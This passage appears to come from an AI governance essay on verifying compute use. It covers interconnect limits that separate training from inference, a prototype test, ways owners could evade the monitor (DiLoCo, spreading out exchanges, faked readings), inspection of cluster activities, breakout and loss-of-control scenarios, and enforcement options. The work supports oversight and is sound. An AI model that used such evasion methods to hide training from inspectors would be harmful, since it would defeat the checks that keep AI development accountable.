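A simpler check relies only on how much data chips exchange. Training a large model requires groups of chips to share gradients continually, but each group can run a finished model without exchanging data with the others. An interconnect limit, which caps traffic between groups of chips inside a cluster, should therefore prevent large-scale training while allowing finished models to run.

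Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this in a project supervised by MIRI's Aaron Scher. They first estimated the traffic for DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. Each exchange of gradients would be about 1.3 terabytes, and a training run might need one about every ten seconds. A group of 72 chips running the finished model would need to send only about 1.4 megabytes per second. By their rough estimate, training needs 100,000 times as much communication.

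They then ran much smaller models on two machines with two chips each. In one comparison, training produced about 1 gigabyte per second of traffic between the machines, while running a model produced roughly 10 kilobytes per second. Generating images produced peaks of about 700 kilobytes per second. They concluded that a hard limit of 1 megabyte per second would allow all the non-training uses they tested but stop the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

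An owner could try to evade the limit with a training method that needs less communication. One such method, DiLoCo, has each machine train on its own for 500 steps before sharing its results. In the researchers' test, it cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which their monitor detected.

An owner could spread each exchange over a longer period to avoid the spikes. At 1 megabyte per second, sending 100 gigabytes would take about 28 hours, so the limit might only delay the training of a small model. For a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, a single exchange would take more than two weeks. If each training step took ten seconds, the chips would do less than an hour and a half of work between exchanges. Better gradient compression would weaken this protection.

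The prototype has other gaps. The monitor is software on the owner's machines, so the owner could easily fake the readings. The limit doesn't prevent training within a single group of chips, and it may not stop some methods of improving an existing model. In reinforcement learning, for example, the chips spend much of their time running the model and relatively little updating it. Automated AI researchers might therefore make considerable progress on a cluster that stayed below the limit.

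Interconnect limits also can't be used on a cluster that is meant to train models. They would be more useful for showing that an owner had paused training, or that an isolated facility such as one of RAND's secure inference centres ran only finished models.

The readings would have to leave the building. The prototype records four signals every 15 seconds. If each reading were an 8-byte number, a cluster of 1,000 machines would produce about 17 kilobits per second, or 17 times what the capped cluster can send out. The monitor could instead report only whether traffic had stayed below the limit, or inspectors could read the records during visits.

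### Motives and activities

Inspectors cannot determine from a cable survey or network tap why an owner chose an air gap, but they can find out what the cluster is doing, which might make the owner's motives less important.

In the earlier example, a rival that saw an air gap put the chance of a breakout at 23%. Suppose inspectors then report finding no forbidden work, and that they would report this for 95% of cautious projects but only 10% of breakouts. The rival's estimate falls to 3%. The rival still doesn't know whether the owner fears thieves or saboteurs, but the answer now matters much less to it.

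Knowing what the cluster is doing also helps with accidents. A well-meaning laboratory can lose control of a model, so even a rival that was certain of the owner's good intentions would want to know whether the cluster was running fully automated AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja recommend tying the threat of sabotage to such activities, which can be done without judging motives.

But inspectors can check only the network's present state, and the rival also worries about what the owner will do later. An owner could pass every inspection while building up its chips and staff, then expel the inspectors and begin a breakout behind an air gap that was already complete. Whether it would do so depends partly on its motives. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that states must be able to detect and respond to dangerous development faster than any one of them can complete a breakout. If a state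 already has AI that can automate research, a breakout may take very little time, even with limited computing power. States might then have to delete such systems, and verifying a deletion looks difficult.

Inspectors may also struggle to define forbidden work. A commercial training run and one for a breakout could look identical until late in the process. A limit on the computing power used in training would be easier to check, but it would stop many harmless projects and gradually become less effective as algorithms improve.

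The case for concentrating on activities is strongest when inspections are frequent and a breakout would take many months, because the rival would have time to respond even if it had misjudged the owner's motives. If a breakout would take only a few weeks, a clean report would soon be out of date, and an air gap that prevents a quick response would alarm the rival again.

### Enforcement when sabotage is blocked

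An inspection is only useful if somebody can act on a bad result. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections, and Hendrycks and Khoja want the threat of disabling a forbidden project to back up any later agreement. An air gap makes cyber sabotage harder, so the owner has less reason to let inspectors in and less to fear if they find a violation.

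Other responses could replace sabotage. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the prospect of a damaging response, such as sanctions, an arms build-up or war, deters cheating. If the violation involved an AI cluster, a rival could also cut off supplies of new chips or speed up its own project. A joint off-switch would work much faster than most of these responses, which take months to have an effect and so depend on inspectors finding a violation early.

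Inspections could also make a rival's threat to strike more believable. A government that would hesitate to start a war over an intelligence estimate might be more willing to act if inspectors had found a forbidden training run, or if the owner had suddenly expelled them. This would strengthen deterrence but would not necessarily make the arrangement safer. The owner might have an innocent reason for expelling inspectors, as Iraq had for obstructing them, and the rival would then be under pressure to carry out its threat.

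A state can stop following a declaration rule without provoking an immediate response. Iran stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities in 2007 and accepted the rule again only in 2015, as part of a negotiated agreement. An eight-year delay would be far too long in an AI race that might be decided in months.

### Current arrangements

Two leading American laboratories have announced arrangements for embedded outside assessors, Anthropic in October 2026 and OpenAI in November. These arrangements are a step towards the third party that Coe and Vaynman describe, since they let outsiders judge a laboratory's work from the inside.

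Embedded assessors could eventually check a network declaration, but a rival government such as China's would have little reason to rely on them because the arrangements are voluntary and domestic.

In September 2026 the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. If a laboratory disconnected a cluster suddenly, its government could use the channel to explain that an intruder had been found, or to give notice beforehand. The other government could not check the explanation, but early notice would give it time to ask questions before deciding whether to act.
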